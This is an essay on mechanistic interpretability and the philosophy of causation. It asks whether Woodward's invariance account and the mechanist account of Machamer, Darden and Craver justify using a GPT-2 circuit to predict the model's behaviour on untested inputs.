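# Invariance, Mechanisms and Extrapolation: What Woodward and the Mechanist Philosophers Justify Saying About Neural Network Circuits

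## What is claimed about circuits, and who appeals to the philosophers?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts responsible and working out how they fit together. They call such a set of parts a circuit. Researchers and philosophers who write about circuits tend to use two accounts from the philosophy of science to say what kind of explanation a circuit gives. In James Woodward's account, a causal explanation rests on a relationship that keeps holding when someone intervenes to change one of the things it relates. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in a 2000 paper that explaining a phenomenon means describing the organised parts and activities that produce it.

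People also want to use circuits to predict what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Whether a circuit justifies such a prediction is a separate question from whether it counts as a mechanism, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Weights, activations and attention heads

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, which vary with the input. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes that token.

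Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head at one position computes a "query", compares it with a "key" at each position it can draw on, and takes in a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. When researchers write that a head "attends to" a word, they mean only that the word's position gets a large share of that weight. Multilayer perceptrons, which sit between the layers of heads, process each position separately.

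### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the indirect object a higher score, or logit, than the subject in 99.3% of them, and the average gap between the two logits (the logit difference) was 3.56.

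Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because of stricter scoring. The 99.3% is how often the model ranks "Mary" above "John", which it can do while ranking a third word above both.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. The circuit Wang and colleagues describe has 26 attention heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

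In the example, the procedure starts at the second "John", where Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads produce the same signal in two steps. A Previous Token Head copies information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went". An Induction Head at the second "John" then matches that word and so detects that the name is repeated. At the final word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal to the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to either "John". The signal contains both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more. The Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

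The last two groups fit the procedure less neatly. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. They found the Backup Name Mover Heads while checking whether they had missed any heads that do the same work as the Name Mover Heads. To their surprise, disabling all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

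Two kinds of experiment support this description. In activation patching, researchers copy a component's activation from one run of the network into another and observe the output. Millière and Buckner give a simple example in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the component carries information that the model uses to answer. Wang and colleagues used a refinement that makes the swap only along chosen connections, to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

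The other experiment, ablation, removes a component's contribution. The crude way is to set the component's activation to zero, but later components may depend on the activation's usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they tried it. They instead replaced the activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information about grammar.

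Ablating every head outside the circuit tests the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness measures how close the two are. Here |F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46 and F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

That figure is only an average over sentences from the same 15 templates. A cruder circuit, without backup or negative heads, was about as faithful. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect they set out to explain. They acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete, though faithful on average.

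### From a circuit to a forecast

Inputs are off-distribution when they come from a different range or mix than the one used for training or testing. Wang and colleagues introduce their work with the thought that by understanding mechanisms "we can better predict out-of-distribution behavior". With the philosophers' help, one could spell out the reasoning like this:

1. A circuit is a causal mechanism.
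2. Causal mechanisms are invariant: the relationships among their parts continue to hold when someone intervenes on those parts.
3. What is invariant holds in new conditions.
4. So a circuit explanation predicts the network's behaviour on untested inputs, where a behavioural fit (a rule inferred from observed inputs and outputs alone) may fail.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that usually appear separately. Step 3 looks the weakest, since a relationship can hold under some changes but not others.

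The argument seems to work in one small case, the indirect object task. Someone who saw only the model's answers could fit at least two rules to them: "give the name that is not the subject of the last clause", or "give the name that occurs only once". Both rules give the same answer on the standard templates. The circuit works by detecting duplicate names, which favours the second rule. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the gift, so that both names recurred. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the errors did not come merely from adding a sentence.

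This is a real but modest prediction from the model's internals. Knowing the circuit was enough to predict the direction of the change but not its size. A procedure that discards repeated names would have no name left to output, yet the model still preferred the right name about three times in four. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. They add that the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these passages, which their analysis had not covered.

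Developers need forecasts because exhaustive testing is often infeasible, as Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. Their example is an imagined system that scans for weapons at an airport and has a hidden weakness. Tests may also fail to show what a system will pursue. A model that behaves well in every test may be following the rule its developers intended, or another rule that gives the same results over the tested range, as the two rules about names do. Such rules give different results only in new situations. If an explanation of the internals supports extrapolation, that is, prediction on inputs unlike the tested ones, developers can find out which rule the model follows before a new situation arises. Otherwise, they have only a more detailed account of behaviour they had already seen. Developers can already trace every operation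 in a network, but, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* observes, such a trace gives no intelligible answer to the question "Is it safe to deploy?"

### What the citations support

Most appeals to the philosophers in this literature do one of two jobs, and the more common is definition. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite Machamer, Darden and Craver for the view that a mechanistic explanation describes the organised entities and activities responsible for a phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite the same paper, along with a 2007 book by Craver, for nearly the same statement. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite both Woodward and the 2000 paper for what "mechanistic" originally meant, an account of how causes produce effects.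 Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite Woodward's 2003 book, next to works by Wesley Salmon and David Lewis, to fix the term "causal-mechanistic". (They go on to require an unbroken chain from cause to effect, which owes more to Salmon than to Woodward.)

Papers also cite the philosophers to justify experiments. Williams and colleagues say a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that "they support intervention", meaning that they show how one might change or control the phenomenon. They cite Woodward and a book by Craver and Darden for this. Millière and Buckner take from Woodward the idea that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y with everything else held fixed. They say this approach to causes directly inspired a technique that deletes a chosen kind of information from a network's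 activations. Kästner and Crook write that good enough mechanistic explanations give "improved prediction and control" of their targets, and cite Craver's 2007 book and a 2017 paper by Woodward, among other sources, in support. Prediction is slightly closer to extrapolation, but a person can predict very well inside the range already studied and badly outside it.

Kästner and Crook do take the longer step, holding that knowing how a system's components work together lets experts predict its behaviour "even for novel situations". The three citations in that sentence are all to machine-learning research, not to Woodward or Craver, whom they cite earlier. Their bibliography does not include the 2000 paper by Machamer, Darden and Craver.

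Kästner and Crook instead offer an example, the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. They argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have exposed this weakness, and that it became easy to predict once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. This is a good example, but it is only one, and they grant that mechanistic work will not precisely predict every effect of deploying a model.

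Other papers don't cite philosophers for the forecast either. Wang and colleagues support their remark about out-of-distribution behaviour with a machine-learning paper from 2020. Millière and Buckner come close to the forecast when they write that manipulating a network's reusable parts has "systematic effects across many inputs and conditions", but they cite nobody for it. When they favour evidence about mechanisms over behavioural evidence, they argue only that input-output behaviour is weak evidence about how a system works inside, because a model could pass a test of reasoning by memorising patterns that go with the right answers. One can accept this argument and still doubt that knowledge of a model's internal workings will carry over to new inputs.

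Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness over a stated distribution of data. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's own on that distribution. This standard is stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, who compare only outputs, but it still does not cover inputs outside the stated distribution. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with predicting future data, they rely on the idea that to understand something is to compress it, and do not appeal to Woodward.

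Joshi and colleagues reject the inference outright. They write that making a model refuse a request by altering its activations does not license the claim that the effect "generalises to novel jailbreaks", meaning new prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They use Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's work on causal inference to address when findings transfer. They cite Craver's 2007 book once in this connection, in a sentence about specifying when success on a proxy measure "should generalise, and when it may not". This passage comes closer than any of the others to using a mechanist philosopher to justify extrapolation, but the citation supports caution about generalising.

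These passages cite Woodward, or Machamer, Darden and Craver, to support step 1 and the practice of intervening mentioned in step 2, but none cites them for step 3. A reader could easily think otherwise, partly because two of the key words mean different things in the two fields.

In machine learning, generalization is a model's success on data it was not trained on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the word this way when they say that the thing to explain about a network is how it generalizes. For Woodward, a generalization is a statement of how one variable changes when another is changed. "The more a Name Mover Head attends to a name, the higher that name's logit" is a causal generalization about GPT-2 small, and it could be true of a model that generalizes terribly to new data. Joshi and colleagues have a third meaning in mind, that findings carry over to new settings, and "extrapolation" is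 a less confusing word for it.

The word "invariance" is more confusing, because it is used in two senses. Kästner and Crook report that certain curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier are "invariant to both fill and colour", so changing a curve's colour does not change the neuron's response. Woodward instead applies the term to relationships, which are of interest because the output varies. Turning the curve changes the neuron's activation, and the causal generalization is invariant if it still correctly describes how the activation changes. Learning that the neuron responds alike to red and blue curves does not yet show whether the link between curves and activation will hold on X-ray images.

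## What does Woodward mean by invariance under intervention?

Invariance grew out of a problem about laws of nature. Many philosophers have held that every successful explanation appeals to a law, and that a law is a general statement without exceptions. Biologists and economists seem to explain things all the time, yet they have hardly any such laws. According to Mendel's law of segregation, for example, each gene of a pair has a 0.5 probability of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell, but the gene variant that makes some house mice tailless does not follow this rule. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, points out that most known laws of physics also break down somewhere, as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism do at scales where quantum effects matter.

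One solution is to suppose that every law with exceptions has an exceptionless law underlying it. If "all Fs are Gs" has exceptions, then perhaps "all Fs are Gs in conditions C" has none, even if nobody can say what C is. Woodward thinks this is far too permissive. For example, it is false that all people with normal brains speak English with a southern US accent. But if the world is deterministic, some very complicated set of conditions, including early exposure to southern English, guarantees that a person with a normal brain will speak that way. The false statement therefore has an exceptionless law underlying it, but it doesn't explain why anyone has a southern accent.

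Woodward proposes that explaining Y by X requires a causal generalization about how Y changes when X changes. The generalization must still hold when something changes X, but it need not be an exceptionless law. Some ways of changing X do not fairly test the generalization, so the proposal depends on an exact notion of intervention.

### The four conditions on an intervention

Suppose that a causal generalization relates X to Y, and that some process I changes X. In a drug trial, X might be whether a patient takes the drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I the experimenters' assignment of patients to groups. Woodward counts I as an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

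- M1: I changes X from the value it would otherwise have had, and the change in X is entirely due to I.
- M2: According to the causal generalization under test, this change in X will change Y.
- M3: I affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all. It does not act on Y directly, change Y's other causes, or change how those causes act on Y. Whatever caused I must also affect Y only through X.
- M4: I is not correlated with other causes of Y.

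A drug trial violates M3 if patients recover because knowing that they are getting the drug makes them hopeful. It violates M4 if the patients who get the drug were healthier to begin with. Both conditions make an exception for causes on the path from I through X to Y. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the treated patients will have fewer bacteria, but this does not spoil the experiment, because the drop in bacteria is on that path.

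Unlike the other three conditions, M2 concerns the claim under test as much as the process. It excludes changes that would not test the claim. None of the four conditions mentions people, so a natural process can also be an intervention if it has the right causes and effects. Scientists call such cases natural experiments.

In Woodward's standard example, falling atmospheric pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, but the reading has no effect on the storm. Someone who knew only that low readings and storms occur together might wonder whether the readings cause the storms. Changing the reading by changing the pressure would not answer this question, because the pressure would also change the storms without going through the reading, which violates M3. Changing the reading by a process that is merely correlated with the pressure would violate M4.

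Woodward suggests using a random number generator instead. The experimenter sets the dial to a high or low reading according to the generator's output and nails it in place. The reading now depends on the generator and no longer on the pressure. If the experimenter does this many times, storms will follow low readings about as often as high ones. The correlation has disappeared, so the reading does not cause the storm.

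*Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expresses this kind of difference in Pearl's notation. Let B be the barometer reading and S the storm. Then P(S | B = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low reading, and P(S | do(B = low)) is the probability given that an intervention has set the reading to low. The first is higher than P(S), the ordinary probability of a storm, while the second equals P(S).

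### "At least some interventions"

Woodward calls a causal generalization invariant if it makes sense to speak of intervening on its variables and if the generalization continues to hold under at least some, but not necessarily all, interventions on them. He deliberately sets this threshold low because the causal generalizations of biology and economics would not meet a higher one.

The definition concerns changes to the variables in the causal generalization. Everything else that could vary is a background condition. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², relates the force between two masses to the size of each mass and the distance between them. The colour of the masses, their electric charge and the Dow Jones average are background conditions. The law is invariant because it still gives the right force after an intervention on a mass or on the distance, not because it continues to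 hold when background conditions change.

Woodward shows why stability under background changes is not enough with the statement "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes". Suppose it is true. It would still have been true if Mars had been somewhere else, if China had had a different leader or if the air pressure in Paris had been higher. Any true statement, however accidental, stays true under changes to things that have no causal connection with it.

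To test the statement by intervention, we have to read it as the claim that putting a coin into Clinton's pocket changes it into a dime. M2 rules out putting in another dime as a test, because the claim does not predict that a dime will change. Putting in a penny is a proper test, and the penny stays a penny. The statement fails under every intervention of this kind, so it is not invariant at all, no matter how many background changes it holds under. The link between barometer readings and storms fails in the same way.

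Woodward uses the threshold to separate causal generalizations from accidental ones. Meeting it means that a generalization survives some interventions, but does not tell us which. A circuit explanation can therefore be invariant in this sense and still fail in a particular new condition.

### Domains and degrees

Woodward uses "domain of invariance" to mean the range of changes over which a relationship continues to hold. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward 2002) illustrates the idea with a block sliding down a slope. The friction on the block is F = μN, where N is the force pressing the block and the surface together and μ is a number that depends on the two materials. On a slope at angle φ, a block of mass m presses on the surface with N = mg cos φ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force of mg sin φ. Subtracting the friction and dividing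 by the mass gives the acceleration, a = g sin φ − μg cos φ.

Suppose μ is 0.3. If someone loads the block so that N rises from 10 to 20 newtons, friction rises from 3 to 6 newtons, as the formula predicts. The causal generalization is therefore invariant under some interventions on N. It fails if N, a variable in the formula, becomes very large, or if someone changes a background condition by greasing or sanding the slope. Friction may still be proportional to N after the greasing, but with a smaller μ, so using 0.3 would give the wrong value. Very large loads and changes to the slope's surface both lie outside the domain of invariance, but the formula still holds inside it.

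A relationship can also break down because of how an intervention produces a value, even when the value itself is within the domain. Over a certain range, a spring stretched by a distance X pulls back with a force F = −KX, where K is a constant for that spring. The relationship breaks down if someone stretches the spring too far, heats it to a high temperature or cuts it with shears. As Woodward notes, it can also break down for a small extension if the intervention bends the spring out of shape, so the formula could hold for one way of producing that extension and not for another. In contrast, within the range where Maxwell's equations hold, it makes no difference how someone moves a charge or changes a field.

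The conditions under which the spring generalization holds also can't be stated neatly. Too many different things could disturb the spring for anyone to list them, so people use phrases like "other things being equal". For the best-established laws, physicists can often state the limits briefly. For instance, Newton's law of gravitation is an excellent approximation at low speeds and in weak gravitational fields.

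Woodward thinks people can use a causal generalization to explain phenomena without knowing where it stops holding. Nineteenth-century physicists used Maxwell's equations to explain electrical phenomena long before anyone knew where the equations fail. They only had to know that the phenomena they were explaining fell within the equations' domain. Woodward therefore keeps the description of the domain separate from the causal generalization itself. Economists, for example, have learned from a series of failures that rational choice theory works better for firms than for individual consumers, which the theory's own principles gave them no reason to expect. Often, especially outside physics, researchers can find out whether a causal generalization covers a new phenomenon only by trying it, "on a case by case basis".

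This causes little difficulty when explaining a case that researchers have already studied. Predicting a new case is harder, because the predictor must establish that the case lies inside the domain before relying on the causal generalization, which does not itself contain that information.

Above the threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Two causal generalizations are easiest to compare when one holds wherever the other does and in further conditions too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. It fails at very high pressures, when the size of the molecules and the attraction between them begin to matter. The van der Waals equation, which for one mole is (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, corrects for the attraction with a and for the size with b. It holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some conditions where that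 law fails, so it is more invariant.

Many pairs of causal generalizations cannot be ranked this way, because each survives changes that the other does not. Woodward then asks which changes matter most in the field concerned. In economics, for example, the Phillips curve is a historical relationship in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Robert Lucas famously argued that the relationship would break down if a government tried to use it, because unemployment would return to its old level once workers and employers expected prices to rise. Economists take this failure seriously because governments do set policy and people do learn from it, but they are not concerned that the curve would also fail after a nuclear war.

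Woodward holds that more widely invariant generalizations give deeper explanations, a view he shares with the economist Trygve Haavelmo. A generalization can be widely invariant even if it applies to few systems. If only one spring in the universe obeyed F = −KX for a certain K, the formula could still hold under a large range of interventions on that spring. By the same reasoning, a causal generalization that is true of only one neural network can explain that network just as well as if it were true of others.

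### What if things had been different?

Woodward connects invariance to explanation by requiring an explanation to answer a range of what he calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Suppose a gas in a rigid container heats up from 300 to 360 kelvin, and its pressure rises by a fifth. On the older view, associated with the philosopher Carl Hempel, one explains the new pressure by deducing it from the gas law together with the temperature and volume. Woodward accepts the deduction but thinks the explanation lies in using the same law to work out what the pressure would have been under other conditions. For example, heating the gas to 450 kelvin would have raised the pressure by half, and a container twice the size would have halved the pressure at any given temperature. Woodward (1997) had already proposed, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, that answering a range of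 such questions is both necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation.

An example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon shows what the test excludes. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant. Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The deduction is valid and its premises may well be true, but the pills do not explain why Mr Jones fails to get pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

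The questions have to be about interventions. In one sense it is true that if the barometer were falling, a storm would be on its way, though nobody could cause a storm by moving the dial. Woodward calls a conditional statement "active" if an intervention makes its "if" clause true, and "passive" otherwise. In another of his examples, a museum hangs all its paintings by Sisley in room 18. A visitor looking at a picture in room 17 can correctly say, as a passive conditional, that if it were a Sisley, it would be in room 18. The active conditional is false, because a Sisley that someone hung in room 17 would stay there.

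A relationship can therefore be very useful for prediction without being invariant. For example, barometer readings predict storms well as long as nobody interferes with the dial. We can use an invariant relationship to work out what would happen under interventions, but only within its domain of invariance. If the gas law broke down whenever someone changed the temperature, we could not use it to calculate what the pressure would have been at 450 kelvin.

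### Is the definition circular?

Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions, which he defines in causal terms. M1 requires that the intervention I cause a change in X, and M3 refers repeatedly to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that critics have, if anything, understated this reliance on causal notions, since an intervention has to meet several causal conditions besides changing X. Woodward accepts that his account cannot reduce causation to something non-causal.

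He denies that the circle is vicious. To find out whether X causes Y, an experimenter needs to know how I affects X, whether I reaches Y by another route and what the other causes of Y are doing. The experimenter does not need to know beforehand whether X causes Y. As Woodward points out, M3 requires that any effect of I on Y go through X, which does not assume that there is such an effect. In the barometer case, the nail meets this condition without affecting the storms. Woodward adds that people do learn about causes from experiments, which would be impossible if they had to know the result before they could recognise a proper experiment.

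Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the objection because it requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism in the system intact, which seems to include any mechanism by which X affects Y. Woodward's conditions avoid the problem because they do not mention the link from X to Y.

The reply rebuts the charge that the definition is empty. But Woodward acknowledges that testing some causal claims then requires assuming that others are true. An experimenter who is wrong about the other routes from I to Y may mistake something else for an intervention.

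### Cartwright's objections

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has criticised the idea that invariance under intervention is the mark of causation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports two of her criticisms, with Woodward's answers. One is that the account is "operationalist", meaning that it accepts only one method of testing for causes and denies that causes exist where nobody can use it. Woodward answers that the account concerns what would happen if an intervention took place, and that there can be a fact about this even when nobody can intervene. Observational data can also support a causal claim, but in his view that is still a claim about what an intervention would do.

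Cartwright also calls the account "monolithic", because it makes one criterion override all the others people use, such as contact in space and time or the transfer of energy. Woodward accepts the description, but asks for a realistic case in which the criteria conflict and one of the others clearly gives the better answer. He says Cartwright has not produced an uncontroversial one.

The criteria conflict in some real cases. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes when lactose is present, because a substance formed from the lactose disables a protein that otherwise blocks their production. Woodward observes that this substance does not obviously transfer energy to the enzymes, yet the two are plainly causally related, and biologists can use the relationship to control whether the bacterium makes the enzymes. This case favours Woodward over anyone who thinks causation requires energy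 transfer. It is a weaker objection to Cartwright, who holds that different criteria suit different causal claims and could agree with Woodward about the bacterium.

In a paper on invariance and causality, Cartwright also objects to the word "intervention" because it suggests that someone can set a feature to any value they like. The formal results linking invariance to causation require only that certain kinds of variation occur in nature. Woodward could probably accept much of this, since his four conditions do not mention people. In a related dispute over how causes show up in probabilities, Hausman and Woodward (2004) granted in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* that Cartwright's comments exposed gaps in their argument. They restated it, though some of the criticisms did not persuade them.

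Cartwright also complains, more importantly for prediction, that accounts like Woodward's help people find causes and apply the word "cause" correctly but offer little guidance on how to use that knowledge. The definition of invariance supports her complaint. A relationship is invariant if it holds under some interventions, but a person who wants to use it needs to know whether it will hold under the intervention they have in mind. That depends on the relationship's domain of invariance, which Woodward leaves to further research.

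### Later refinements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry words the four conditions differently from the 2000 paper, dropping M2 and requiring I to be the only cause of X. An intervention therefore cuts X off from all its usual causes, as the nail does with the dial. The entry also describes "soft" interventions, which Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied. These add an independent influence on X but leave its usual causes in place. For example, if researchers give randomly chosen people extra money, their income changes but still depends on their jobs.

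The entry also discusses in what sense an intervention must be possible. On one view, we only need to be able to set a variable to a new value in the equations and calculate what follows. On the other, which Woodward finds better in several cases, there must also be a coherent account of what the intervention would be. The Moon's gravity causes the tides, although perhaps no physical process could change the Moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward still counts the intervention as possible, because Newton's theory determines what would happen. But nobody has any idea what changing a raven into a kitten would be, so for Woodward being a raven is not a cause of anything.

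The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* explain why being able to calculate one quantity from another isn't enough to establish causation, using an example that Woodward credits to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. One can rearrange the equation that links the Moon's pull to the tides, put in different values for the tides and calculate a different pull, but nobody would conclude that the tides cause the Moon's gravity.

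In later work on biology, Woodward treats stability under changes in background conditions as a feature of causal relationships that comes in degrees. He distinguishes it from specificity, which depends partly on how close a relationship comes to having one cause for one effect. A relationship could be very stable but not very specific, or the reverse.

People's causal judgements seem to track this kind of stability, though they do not give every background change equal weight. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe discusses a woman whose genes are connected with her illiteracy only while a certain background condition holds. People who consider what would happen without that condition will be inclined to say that her genes are not really the cause. Knobe argues that value judgements, as well as estimates of probability, influence which alternatives people consider.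 This may well be true of how people pick out causes, but whether a prediction about a new case is correct depends on which background conditions have actually changed, including any that nobody considered.

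## What do Machamer, Darden and Craver mean by a mechanism?

Woodward's account applies to any relationship between variables, and it can be used without looking inside the thing being explained. The gas law, for example, does not mention molecules. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), by contrast, began *Thinking about Mechanisms* by observing that people in many sciences are not satisfied with an explanation until somebody describes how the parts work. They then tried to define what such a description is about.

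Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up to termination conditions. They limit their account to molecular biology and neurobiology, and leave open whether the definition also fits cognitive mechanisms.

### From set-up to termination

Entities are things such as molecules and cell membranes, and activities are what these things do, such as binding, bending or diffusing. Machamer and colleagues insist on both because an entity causes something only by doing something. Pneumonia, for example, disappears because of what penicillin does. Machamer and colleagues follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in treating "cause" as a very general word that gets its meaning from more specific verbs, like "push" and "burn". Organisation covers where the entities are, which way they face, and the order,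 speed and duration of their activities.

Their main example is how a nerve cell takes in sodium when an electrical signal reaches it. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The membrane contains channel proteins, each with a corkscrew-shaped section that carries positive charges. The arriving signal repels these charges, which makes the corkscrew turn and opens a pore. Another section of the protein then bends into the pore, where its own pattern of charges makes the channel selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in and the voltage inside rises, peaking at roughly 50 millivolts positive.

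The set-up conditions include the arriving signal, the shape and charges of the channel, and the difference in sodium concentration between the inside and outside of the cell. The termination condition is the raised sodium level and voltage. Machamer and colleagues avoid calling these "inputs" and "outputs", because most of the set-up is part of the mechanism rather than something that goes into it. Temperature, acidity and certain drugs also affect how the channel works. Biologists often leave these factors unstated and assume that other things are equal.

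In their definition, Machamer and colleagues call mechanisms "regular" because they work in the same way, always or for the most part, "under the same conditions". Regularity in this sense gives no reason to expect that the sodium channel will work as usual in a much hotter cell.

A complete description also has no gaps. If someone writes a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity by which one stage produces the next, and an arrow that nobody can fill in leaves part of the phenomenon unexplained. But descriptions have to stop somewhere. Biologists could go on to describe the quantum mechanics of each chemical bond, and they rarely do. Machamer and colleagues say that a field's explanations "bottom out" in the entities and activities that its members accept as basic, at least for their purposes. In molecular biology and neurobiology they found four kinds of basic activity:

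- geometrico-mechanical, such as fitting and turning
- electro-chemical, such as attracting and bonding
- energetic, such as diffusion
- electro-magnetic, such as the conduction of nerve impulses

Other fields stop elsewhere, and the stopping place can change as a field develops.

A description that bottoms out in familiar activities makes a phenomenon intelligible, but it may still be wrong. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA had holes of different shapes, which different amino acids fitted into before joining to form a protein. Biologists understood each kind of step, and the mechanism could have put the amino acids in order. But species with very different DNA turned out to have very similar RNA in their ribosomes, where most of the cell's RNA is. Such similar RNA was unlikely to have holes different enough to make such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues acknowledge that the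 proposal made protein synthesis intelligible even though it was false. So the fact that a circuit diagram is easy to follow is no evidence that the network works that way. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects more generally that very many models of one phenomenon can meet the mechanists' core conditions, so the mechanists need further constraints.

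### Woodward's reply

Woodward replied in 2002 that the definition was "unexceptionable as far as it goes", but he wanted an account of production that did not depend on one discipline's list of activities. Regularity alone cannot make a relationship productive, because barometer readings and storms regularly go together even though the readings don't produce the storms. He proposed that a productive relationship must be invariant under at least some interventions.

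He also proposed a test for whether someone has divided a system into its real parts. A system is modular if it is possible, in principle, to change how one part behaves without changing how the others behave. If altering the generalization for one supposed part automatically alters the generalization for another, the division is probably wrong. Woodward combined these ideas in a condition he calls MECH. A representation is an acceptable model of a mechanism only if:

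1. it describes an organised set of parts;
2. a causal generalization that is invariant under interventions describes how each part behaves;
3. it is possible to change each of these generalizations independently of the others;
4. the representation lets us see, from the first three points, how the overall output will vary if someone manipulates the input to a part or changes the part itself.

The block on the slope meets the third requirement. Greasing the slope changes the friction formula but not gravity's pull. Moving the apparatus somewhere with weaker gravity changes the force pressing the block against the slope, but friction should still be the same multiple of that force.

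Woodward's biological example is again the response of *E. coli* to lactose. In François Jacob and Jacques Monod's model of this system, the lac operon, three structural genes code for the enzymes that digest lactose, and a nearby stretch of DNA, the operator, controls access to them. A separate regulatory gene, I, produces a repressor protein. Without lactose, the repressor binds to the operator and the cell cannot transcribe the structural genes. When lactose is present, the cell turns some of it into allolactose, which binds to the repressor and disables it, so transcription goes ahead.

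Suppose a mutation stops gene I from making the repressor. If the system is modular, this leaves the structural genes permanently switched on but does not affect how they work. The cell should then make full levels of the enzymes whether or not lactose is present, and this is what happens. Now suppose the cell also has a mutation in Z, the structural gene for one of the enzymes, and so cannot make that enzyme. If a researcher introduces DNA with working copies of both genes, the cell makes the enzyme for a while and then stops. The obvious interpretation is that the new Z gene is active at first because there is no repressor to block it, while the new I gene gradually produces enough repressor to shut it down.

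A rival model, in which lactose switches the structural genes on directly, also implies that a normal cell makes the enzymes when lactose is present and not otherwise. The two models differ over the mutants, because on the rival model a cell without the repressor would still need lactose to make the enzymes. So a model of the parts can support a prediction that observations of normal behaviour do not settle, much as the duplicate-name circuit did for GPT-2 small. The prediction about the mutants depends on modularity, because if the mutation in gene I had also damaged the operator, a biologist who assumed that the rest of the system was intact could have wrongly predicted the result of the later experiment.

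The example also shows why Woodward was unhappy with a list of basic activities. Each step in the operon may fit one of the four kinds, but the overall effect of allolactose on enzyme production does not obviously fit any of them. We also cannot call the overall effect productive just because every step is, since a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final effect.

Woodward doubted that psychology meets MECH as often as mechanics and molecular biology do. Psychologists often explain a mental ability with a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, but they rarely give convincing evidence that one could change what happens in one box without changing the others. He therefore doubted that the diagrams describe genuine mechanisms. A circuit diagram with labelled groups of attention heads needs the same kind of evidence. MECH may also be too demanding for some biological systems. In a later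 paper, *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward again emphasises modularity and agrees with the philosopher John Dupré that mechanistic explanation may not suit many biological systems.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

A roundworm backs away when something touches its head. Many of its cells play no part in this, and the 2000 definition includes no test for identifying the ones that do. Craver supplied a test in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* by joining the two traditions. He kept the view that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing its parts and their activities, and used Woodward's interventions to decide which parts are relevant.

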